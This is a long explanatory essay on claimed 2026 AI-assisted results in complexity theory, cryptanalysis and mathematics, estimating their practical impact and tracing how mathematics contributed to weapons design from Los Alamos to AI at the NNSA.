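A month before the lattice papers, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, a puzzle about n switches that can each be on or off. Each rule in the puzzle mentions at most three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on", and the question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps.

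Better algorithms had already reduced the running time for 3SAT with n variables to about 1.31^n. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the base of this exponential cannot be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Formally, they hypothesized that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3SAT in O(2^(εn)) time. Researchers have used this hypothesis to derive limits on how fast hundreds of other problems can be solved.

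According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both new algorithms take

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps. They count all the settings that satisfy the rules, which also reveals whether there are any. Because √(log n) eventually grows faster than log log n, the exponent grows more slowly than n, and this contradicts the hypothesis.

The saving is tiny. Suppose the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2. With n = 2^16 (65,536 switches), log log n and √(log n) both equal 4 and cancel, so the formula gives 2^n, the same as trying every setting. The exponent falls to half of n only when n = 2^256, about 10^77 switches.

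The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before its algorithm does anything other than try every setting. The main version tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix, which achieves the running time above, still tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules of the puzzle). That number has 39,457 digits. Better parameters could lower these thresholds, and Anthropic's algorithm might have different ones.

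Even a much lower threshold would not help against a cipher like AES. In principle, a code-breaker could turn the search for an AES-128 key into a 3SAT problem and run the new algorithm on it. But the problem would need tens of thousands of variables, because it has to represent the intermediate steps of the encryption as well as the key. With 30,000 variables, the algorithm would have to shrink the exponent by a factor of more than 230 just to match trying all 2^128 keys.

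### How well checked are the refutations?

The Lean proof that OpenAI published with its paper covers a slightly weaker result. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the formal version has (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n. Either running time would refute the hypothesis. Szeider found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker running time, but he did not judge the proof.

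On 27 October, the day after the announcement, Popular AI reported that independent review was still under way, and no outside group appears to have announced a completed review since. Brunner and colleagues, a group centred on MIT, take both refutations as correct and build on them, which suggests that specialists find them credible. Two rival companies also presented algorithms with the same running time, which is some reassurance. The refutations are therefore probably right, but neither is as well confirmed as the Riemann hypothesis proof that followed in November.

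Brunner and colleagues show that most of the results the breakthrough undermined are easy to repair, although a *WIRED* headline said it had made decades of computer science research "irrelevant". They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It says that no algorithm can solve puzzles like 3SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the puzzle. An algorithm that took 2^(L^0.99) steps would violate it, but the new algorithms are not that fast.

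Many of the limits that follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive under the older hypothesis, only slightly weakened. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a planar network exactly once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out any method with an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the older hypothesis still rules out exponents such as n^0.49. But the older hypothesis is too weak to separate limits that differ only by logarithmic factors, so some sharper results lose their support.

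The refutations are also a long way from showing that P = NP. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis failed too, Brunner and colleagues would fall back on the weaker claim that the exponent is at least some fixed power of L, such as L^0.1. Even if that claim failed, there might still be no quasi-polynomial algorithm. Only a polynomial-time algorithm would prove that P = NP.

### Attacks on lattices by ordinary computers

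According to a footnote by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has already led to new attacks on structured lattices. The group says these attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly subexponential time. It doesn't name them or give their exact running times, so the computing resources they would need at real key sizes remain unconfirmed.

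The October 2026 paper *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* gives an example of a "slightly subexponential" running time. Its randomized algorithms for ordinary computers take 2^O(n/ln ln n) steps and a similar amount of memory, where n is the total number of unknown coefficients (512 for ML-KEM-512). They cover structured problems, including module learning with errors.

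For n = 512, ln ln n is only 1.83. If the hidden constant were 1, the attack would take about 2^280 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every AES-128 key. The divisor ln ln n reaches 4 only when n is about 5 × 10^23. The main advance is that the running time is proven and applies to structured lattices. Researchers had known since at least 2011 that small errors allow subexponential attacks on learning with errors, though one early method needed a subexponential number of equations, many more than a real scheme reveals.

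### Does a theorem's fame predict its danger?

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. RSA keys are products of primes, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls the hypothesis important to cryptography, so a proof might sound like a threat to encryption.

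The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified within about a day that the proof is valid and that its formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a similar conjecture about primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. The joint certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes a separate check of five statements, some related to the generalized version. The check found that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The generalized result is therefore well supported but has had less outside confirmation than the original.

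Neither result has led to an attack on a cipher. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that researchers had already proved some results in computing by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. An attack seems unlikely because anyone could already run the algorithms involved without waiting for a proof of the hypothesis.

Testing whether a number is prime is a good example. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test that tries various bases, looking for one that shows the number is composite. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n has such a base no larger than 2(ln n)², so testing a 2048-bit number means trying at most about 4 million bases. A proof of the hypothesis would make that guarantee unconditional. But programs that generate RSA keys have long tried a few dozen random bases instead, which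 leaves a negligible risk of error. Since 2002, mathematicians have also had a polynomial-time test that doesn't depend on an unproven hypothesis. Knowing that a number is composite doesn't reveal its factors, so none of these tests breaks RSA.

A reviewer has to ask what someone could compute with a new result that they couldn't compute before. A dangerous result usually contains a new procedure, such as a way to test guesses about a secret isogeny, whereas a proof of something widely assumed to be true doesn't make existing programs any faster. Kani's theorem, which supplied the basis for the isogeny test, was little known outside his field, and the missing step in the attack on HAWK was just as obscure. But most obscure theorems are harmless, like most famous ones, so obscurity doesn't predict danger any better than fame does.

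The Riemann proof might still contain such a procedure. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia. Its techniques could be useful elsewhere, but nobody has reported a cryptographic use.

### From theorem to practical break

An algorithm on paper has to pass several steps before it can break a deployed scheme.

1. Someone confirms that the algorithm is correct.
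2. Someone calculates its cost at real key sizes, including all the constants that asymptotic notation hides.
3. The algorithm works with the exact parameters of the deployed scheme.
4. A programmer turns it into a program that recovers keys.
5. An attacker obtains hardware that can run the program in a useful time.

| Result | Correctness | Cost at real size | Program | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
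| Attack on SIKE (2022) | Confirmed by running it | Under an hour to 20 hours on one core | Yes | Ordinary PC |
| Attack on HAWK-512 (2026) | Proved | 2^108 steps | Runs on the smaller HAWK-256 | None fast enough |
| Shor's algorithm against 2048-bit RSA (1994) | Proved | Detailed estimates, which keep falling | Small demonstrations only | No large enough quantum computer |
| Anthropic's algorithm against ML-KEM-512 (2026) | Main claims formalized in Lean | Far more than 2^1000 quantum operations | None announced | None |
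| OpenAI's 3SAT algorithm (2026) | Weaker version formalized in Lean | No better than exhaustive search | No practical use for one | None |

An apparent attack can fail at real parameters, as two papers together show. Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng proved in 2026 that a fast enough quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem would solve a family of module problems similar to the one in ML-KEM. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) had already given an algorithm for one version of that problem.

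The two results don't combine into an attack on ML-KEM. Ivezic explains that the algorithm of Bai and colleagues needs quasi-polynomially many samples, while the known translations supply only polynomially many. The algorithm also requires arithmetic modulo a power of two, and ML-KEM works modulo 3,329, which is prime. Wen and Zheng's theorem assumes errors that follow a bell curve, whereas ML-KEM generates its errors by a process like counting coin tosses. The theorem also concerns finding the secret numbers, but ML-KEM's security proof relies on the difficulty of telling its equations from random ones. A later paper might close any one of these gaps, but an attacker would need to deal with all of them.

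AI systems can speed up both programming an attack and estimating the computing resources it needs. Mythos 5 did the programming for the attack on SIKE. Within two weeks of its first members receiving the results, the Cryptography Incident Review Group had used AI models to help optimize Anthropic's lattice algorithm and estimate the resources it needs.

An algorithm's growth rate can improve without any practical gain. In 2023 Oded Regev found a variant of Shor's factoring algorithm that needs roughly k^1.5 quantum operations per run for a k-bit number, instead of k^2. For a 2048-bit key, each run would need about 45 times fewer operations if the constant factors were equal. But the quantum computer has to repeat the run about √k times, which is also about 45 for such a key, so the total number of operations hardly changes. The cryptographer Martin Ekerå cautioned in Quanta Magazine's *Thirty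 Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) that beating the best existing versions of Shor's algorithm in practice would take further optimization.

Reducing the constants can matter more. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, reports that Google greatly sped up the known quantum attack on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Quantum computers make errors, so each reliable qubit has to combine several physical ones. The quantum computing company Oratomic reduced the hardware requirement by showing that only three or four might be enough on machines built from neutral atoms. Cloudflare concluded that quantum computers able to break today's public-key encryption are likely to arrive significantly earlier than the usual forecasts of 2035 or later.

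## What would faster optimization and simulation give their holder?

Faster algorithms have many uses besides code-breaking. Airlines, armies and chip makers use optimization to pick the best of a vast number of possible plans. Engineers use simulation to calculate how a wing or a power grid will behave before anyone builds it. An organization with secret algorithms that ran these calculations ten times as fast could do as much with one data center as its rivals do with ten.

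Rivals would struggle to detect this advantage. They can estimate an organization's hardware from chip sales, construction sites and electricity use, but a better algorithm changes none of these. The holder can also install it on every machine within days, while building nine more data centers takes years.

Extra machines speed up almost any work that divides into parallel pieces, but a faster algorithm helps only with the problem it solves. How much it helps depends on the problem's size and its share of the whole job. An algorithm is also easier to steal than hardware, because a thief can copy it in seconds.

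### Linear programming and military planning

In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised the simplex method for linear programming. At that time, a "program" was a military plan for training, supply or deployment. Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums.

Suppose an air force has 100 crews and 180 units of fuel for one day of supply flights. A large aircraft carries 6 tons and burns 3 units of fuel, a small one carries 4 tons and burns 1 unit, and each flight needs its own crew. The planner chooses x large flights and y small ones to maximize the tonnage, 6x + 4y, while keeping x + y at or below 100 and 3x + y at or below 180.

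The permitted plans form a four-sided region on a graph, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves to a better neighbouring corner until there is none. Here it can start with no flights and move to 60 large flights, which deliver 360 tons, and then to 40 large flights and 60 small ones, which deliver 480. The next corner, 100 small flights, delivers only 400, so 480 tons is the maximum.

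Real plans have far too many corners to list, but the method usually visits only a tiny fraction of them. Even so, the Air Force's first computers were too slow for full-size plans, so its planners used simpler methods for several years. Dantzig's work was soon public, and oil companies used it in the 1950s to decide how to blend fuel.

Leonid Kantorovich had developed similar methods in Leningrad in 1939, after a plywood producer asked for help scheduling its machines. Soviet planners made little use of them for about two decades, so the country gained almost nothing from its eight-year lead over the United States.

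### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recording of ground vibrations, into its separate frequencies. Calculating n frequencies directly from n measurements takes about n² steps, because every frequency depends on every measurement. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method, known as the fast Fourier transform. It separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the two results in about n steps. It transforms each half by splitting it again in the same way, and so on. Each of the log₂ n rounds of splitting takes about n steps, so the total is about n log₂ n.

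| Measurements, n | Direct method, n² | Fast method, n log₂ n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million |

On a machine that performs a million steps a second, a transform of a million measurements would take nearly 12 days by the direct method and 20 seconds by the fast one. Someone without the fast algorithm would need 50,000 such machines to match its speed. For a thousand measurements they would need only 100, so the hardware needed to make up for lacking the algorithm grows with the number of measurements.

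The 1965 publication resulted partly from efforts to ban nuclear tests. The physicist Richard Garwin learned of Tukey's idea while both men were advising the US government on science. Garwin wanted to detect Soviet underground nuclear tests from seismic recordings, since a treaty banning such tests would be hard to enforce otherwise. He persuaded Cooley, who worked at IBM, to program the method, but hid this purpose and told him that it was for studying crystals of helium-3.

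The fast Fourier transform is now used in medical scanners, mobile phones and military radar. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out essentially the same method in about 1805, while calculating the orbits of asteroids, but never published it.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms

AI systems now search for faster algorithms. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores candidates. Language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then stores the promising ones as examples for later rounds.

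A language model's mistakes do little damage here because a faulty program scores badly. But the approach works only where a computer can measure success, and people have to define success first, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a way of combining two tables of numbers that underlies most scientific computing and AI. The school method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 ordinary multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

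Programmers can apply such a method to a large matrix by dividing it into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then dividing each block in the same way. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of division would use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. In practice, extra additions and data movement can cancel this saving. The original version also relied on complex arithmetic, in which each multiplication requires at least three ordinary ones. A month later, Dumas and Pernet (2025) removed this obstacle in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, with a version that uses only rational coefficients.

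A more modest result was more useful to Google. Its data centers waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for deciding which machine should take each job. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, equivalent to seven extra machines for every thousand. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the gain if Google had not published it.

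### Amdahl's law

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) that Google runs when training its Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel became 23% faster on average, but that total training time fell by only 1%.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl explained this kind of disappointment in 1967. If a fraction p of a program's running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

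1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a simulation takes 100 hours and spends 60 of them solving equations. An algorithm that solves the equations ten times faster cuts those 60 hours to 6, but the other 40 hours remain. The total is 46 hours, so the simulation runs about 2.2 times faster. Even an instant solution would leave 40 hours, for a speed-up of 2.5. By the same formula, Google's figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time.

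The gain in accuracy can be smaller still. Many simulations divide space into cells and time into short steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. If the 2.2-fold speed-up carried over to the finer grid, the same computing time would allow cells only about 18% narrower. Someone who wanted to test many designs, rather than simulate one in more detail, could test 2.2 times as many.

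### Which results of 2026 changed practice?

The most striking results of 2026 in this area concern the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. Roughly, ω is the smallest power such that two large n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω steps. The school method takes about n^3 steps and Strassen's about n^2.81. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger et al., 2026) lowered the best proven upper limit on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

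On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This was a far bigger step, but the proof did not construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Four weeks later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an independent proof that does construct an algorithm. The bound is therefore well supported, but neither proof has sped up any real computation.

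OpenAI claimed on 24 November that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, which would mean that nobody can find a method with a smaller exponent. The claim remains unconfirmed. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI formalized the central statement in Lean, but as of 30 November Maier had found no independent run of the check and no public assessment by a specialist.

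A theorem that sets a minimum number of operations for a computation would limit how fast a rival's secret method could be. OpenAI claims in a paper that multiplying two n × n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, while the school method uses a trillion multiplications. The theorem would still allow a secret method that uses up to 2,000 times fewer multiplications than the school method, although nobody has published anything close to that.

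The results that did change practice were improvements to existing software and hardware. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, lists several:

- Engineers put a circuit that AlphaEvolve designed into Google's next generation of AI chips.
- Google's Spanner database cut the amount of extra data it writes to storage by 20%.
- Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry software, sped up its models of the forces between atoms about fourfold.
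- Substrate, a semiconductor company, made its simulations of chip manufacturing several times faster.
- FM Logistic improved the efficiency of its routes by 10.4%.

These are the companies' own figures, and nobody appears to have checked them independently. Some are also less impressive in absolute terms, such as FM Logistic's improvement, which saves about 15,000 kilometres a year, much less than one long-haul truck typically covers. The gains in chemistry and chip simulation matter more, because a laboratory that can test several times as many candidates may find a better one sooner.

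### A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems

The extreme case would be a fast, practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem. This is a problem in NP that every other problem in NP can be translated into, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The first known example was SAT, the general form of the 3SAT puzzle about switches and rules. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are far too slow to qualify.

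Whoever held a practical algorithm could break public-key encryption. In logistics, the algorithm would find the best routes and timetables, but the savings would depend on how good the existing plans are. Optimization software often calculates an upper limit on how much a plan could be improved. If a delivery company knows its plan is within 2% of the best, a perfect algorithm can save it at most 2%.

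Chip designers could find the best layout by any standard they can state precisely. They could also check whether any sequence of inputs up to a given length makes a circuit fail. Current tools can do this check for many designs but stop without an answer on some.

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper on the five worlds pointed out that, in machine learning, a computer could find the simplest program that fits a set of examples. Developers now train models by adjusting billions of numbers step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best fit. Even with such a method, they would still need good examples, and the simplest program might be wrong about cases unlike those examples.

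Proof search might be the most powerful use. Deciding whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. Kurt Gödel raised a version of this problem in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. The holder could also search for a new program together with a proof that it is correct and fast, using one secret algorithm to find others.

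Even here, the exact running time would matter. At 40 characters a line, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 680 million characters. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that took n² steps to find a proof of n characters would need about 15 years, and one that took n³ steps would need 10 billion years.

### Why existing solvers do so well

NP-completeness describes the hardest inputs, and the problems people need to solve are often much easier. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming can be very slow on some inputs. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which a standard version of the method visits all 2^n corners, but companies kept using it because such problems hardly ever arise in practice.

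SAT solvers succeed by learning from failed guesses. For example, a solver might be given three rules: "A or B is on", "A is off or C is on" and "A is off or C is off". If it turns A on, C would have to be both on and off, which is impossible. The solver records that A must be off, so by the first rule B must be on. In a large problem, one recorded rule can rule out an enormous number of settings.

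Competition results suggest that most practical problems are either easy or very hard. In one category of a 2026 contest for problems closely related to SAT, the best solver finished 179 of 208 problems, with a median time of about half a second, according to results from CRIL, a French computer science laboratory.

More hardware helps little with the rest. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the best single-core solver in the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, while an 800-core system solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds. The 800-core system delivered its answers much sooner, but it solved only 9% more problems with up to 32 times as much processor time for each.

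AI-written improvements have also been modest so far. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents rewrite leading SAT solvers over 70 rounds, using problems from the 2024 competition to measure progress. On problems from the 2025 competition, their best solver finished 347, 4% more than the 334 finished by that year's official winner on the same machines. The researchers ran this comparison themselves. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) went further in one respect by having an AI agent write a competitive solver for a related kind of logic problem without any human-written code.

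A practical algorithm for every NP-complete problem would help most with problems that current solvers fail on, such as recovering a full AES key, and would add little where they already finish in half a second.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time, and engineers use them to simulate weather, engines and aircraft. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys these equations always stays smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it does not always do so. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains that, in rare cases, the equations give a fluid infinite speed at some points, which cannot happen in nature.

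OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the result is correct. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported in September that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted the result. Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI heard of the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made and then adopted a method they had been using. OpenAI denies this.

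Even if the proof is right, it does not help anyone compute a flow faster. A typical simulation divides the fluid into cells and repeatedly updates each cell's velocity and pressure from the values around it, and the proof does not change that procedure. It concerns a special flow in which a vortex tightens and spins ever faster. Because a real fluid is made of molecules, the equations would stop describing it before its speed became infinite.

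A faster program for computing flows would predict the same flow to the same accuracy with less computation. Its holder could confirm the advantage by timing it against existing software. The mathematics behind the proof might eventually lead to such a program. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could provide "a new toolkit" and lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. So far, mathematicians have struggled to learn anything from the 166-page paper.

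## How much has mathematics contributed to weapons design?

Weapons designers were among the first to rely on large-scale simulation. In the 1940s they used it for problems they could neither solve exactly nor study fully in a laboratory, and other scientists later adopted some of their methods. But the designers also needed measurements, materials, factories and tests.

The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "real mathematics has no effects on war". By "real" he meant deep work, such as number theory and relativity. He knew that armies used ballistics and aerodynamics, but he considered the mathematics in them ugly and dull. Skovsmose, in *Hardy's deep sigh*, calls Hardy's claim about war "the thesis of innocence".

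### Wartime calculation at Los Alamos

In 1942, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, two physicists at Berkeley, found a more exact equation for how neutrons spread through fissile material. A team with desk calculators used it to estimate how much material an atomic bomb would need. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that the estimate was several times larger than some earlier ones, but that a bomb still looked feasible. The Berkeley group's conclusions helped persuade the US government to commit to building one.

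The Los Alamos laboratory opened the next year. Its theorists relied on numerical approximations because their equations had no exact solution and fissile material was too scarce for many experiments. The first "computers" there were people, mostly women, working with desk calculators. The laboratory later added IBM punched-card machines. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) ranks the facility among the most advanced of the war. The mathematician John von Neumann used the IBM machines while studying explosive shock waves for the plutonium bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum.

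Lewis writes on the Los Alamos laboratory's website that numerical methods replaced many live experiments and helped the laboratory produce two weapon designs in 27 months. The theorists still had to wait for experimenters to measure the properties of plutonium, which scientists had discovered only in 1940 and knew little about. Even with those measurements, the laboratory did not trust its plutonium design until a full-scale test succeeded in July 1945.

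The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Roughly five-sixths of this paid for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced fissile material, while about 4% paid for Los Alamos, including all its mathematicians. These figures understate the value of the calculations, which were used to set the plants' production targets, but no calculation could have replaced the plants.

### The Monte Carlo method

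In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was recovering from an illness and playing solitaire. *A bit of history* quotes his recollection of wondering how often a game would come out successfully. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, far too many to check. Ulam realized he could play many games and count the successes instead.

If 30 games out of 100 succeed, the estimate is 30%, with a typical error of about 4.6 percentage points. After 10,000 games the error falls to about 0.46 points. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many games, which is too many to play by hand but feasible on the first electronic computers, which were just becoming available.

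The same idea works for particles. To estimate how much radiation gets through a hospital wall, a computer can follow imaginary particles one at a time. It uses random numbers to determine how far each particle travels and what happens when it hits an atom. Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, recounts that von Neumann outlined this approach for neutrons in fissionable material in a letter of March 1947. The historian Peter Galison, quoted in Understanding Society (2015), explains that the laboratory needed the method because experiments could not show what happened inside the material in enough detail, and theory led to equations that nobody could solve.

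The random choices have to follow the real probabilities, which come from measurements. Suppose a particle has a 50% chance of getting through each layer of a ten-layer wall, but measurements put it at 55%. The simulation will predict that 0.25% of particles get through the whole wall, when the true figure is 0.10%. Simulating more particles makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

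The method soon spread beyond weapons. The Rand Corporation and two government bodies held a symposium on it in Los Angeles in 1949. Banks now use it to price financial products, and hospitals use it to plan radiotherapy. *Hitting the Jackpot* (Summerscales, 2023) names artificial intelligence as another use. The method could have spread much earlier if the physicist Enrico Fermi had published it. According to Metropolis, Fermi used the same technique in Rome in the early 1930s.

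### Calculation in the hydrogen bomb program

Metropolis, Frankel and Anthony Turkevich used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to run a simplified model of a thermonuclear reaction. Los Alamos reviewed the results in the spring of 1946, and Metropolis recalled that they gave "cause for guarded optimism" about a hydrogen bomb.

That optimism was misplaced. In 1950 more careful calculations by Ulam and others indicated that the design would not work. The calculations saved the laboratory from building a failure but did not provide a working design. In 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller proposed a different one, based on an idea about physics rather than a theorem. A proof checker could have confirmed every step of the 1946 arithmetic without revealing that the model was too simple.

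The Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern* credits a Los Alamos computer called MANIAC with the calculations for the first hydrogen bomb. The United States tested that device on a Pacific atoll in November 1952, in an operation involving more than 11,000 people.

### Ufimtsev and stealth aircraft

Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves it reflects. A flat metal plate behaves much like a mirror, so tilting it sends most of the wave away from the radar. Much of the remaining echo comes from the plate's edges. A common approximation in the 1950s treated each patch of metal as part of an endless flat sheet, so it was inaccurate near edges.

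Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, worked out a correction for the extra electric currents that a radar wave produces near edges. He published it openly in the book *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962). According to its abstract, he compared his results with both exact theory and experiments. In later lecture slides, Ufimtsev (2014) described methods of this kind as limited in accuracy but good enough for useful estimates. Because his result was an approximation tested against measurements, a system that produced only proofs might not have found it or been able to show that it could be trusted.

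MiGFlug's *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth* says that the Soviet military allowed publication because it saw no use for the work in weapons. MiGFlug is a commercial website, so this explanation needs better support, but it fits what followed. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a page on a personal website, says that Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed's Skunk Works division, read the translation and turned the theory into a computer program within months. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* says that the theory was central to Lockheed's design methods. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, called it the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth.

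Lockheed's engineers could now compare the radar echoes of many shapes before building any of them. Their early program could handle only flat panels, which is why the F-117 is so angular. Two smaller prototypes, known as Have Blue, began flying in 1977, and the F-117 entered service in 1983, 21 years after Ufimtsev's book. Northrop also used his theory for the B-2 bomber, whose curved surfaces required much more computation.

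Making an aircraft stealthy took more than mathematics. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so cutting the range to a tenth requires shrinking the echo 10,000-fold. Tiny defects matter at that level, and Rich recalled that a Have Blue prototype once showed up clearly on radar because three screws were not quite tight. Lockheed also needed coatings that absorb radar waves, outdoor ranges for measuring models, and computers to keep the unstable aircraft flying. Both Have Blue prototypes crashed during testing.

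Soviet engineers had the book nine years before the American translation, but the Soviet Union never put a comparable aircraft into service. An openly published result therefore helped a rival more than its author's own country. The rival had an aircraft industry that could use the result and an engineer who recognized what it was for.

### AI in today's weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, now uses AI in its design work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that an OpenAI model was running on one of its classified supercomputers. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it had designed with help from AI. The vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target, but is not itself a weapon.

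The NNSA says it developed Aires Tide seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than traditional manufacturing would allow. The agency still dropped the vehicle from an aircraft twice to see how it performed, and plans to use the data to improve later designs.

The agency's head, Brandon Williams, denies that just anyone could get a useful weapon design by asking an AI model. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), he emphasizes the government's classified data and powerful computers. He has an interest in reassuring the public, but laboratory researchers make a similar point. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial language models often answer the laboratories' questions poorly because they lack this specialized data. According to Scientific American,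 the government also plans to have AI search its archive of old weapons tests and experiments.

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. The Department of Energy says that many design elements are now tested only on computers. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) attributes confidence in such simulations to decades of development and calibration against extensive testing. It concludes that no equivalent methods exist for checking the large AI models that laboratories are starting to use.

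Outside experts mostly expect AI to help countries that already have nuclear weapons. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by a US defence agency, drew on a survey and interviews with specialists. It concluded that AI could make a nuclear program more efficient, but could not produce fissile material or replace practical experience, and would not greatly reduce the program's overall cost. The study predates the strongest current models, but better models would not remove the need for fissile material. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) likewise describes access to nuclear material, more than information, as the main obstacle for a non-state group.

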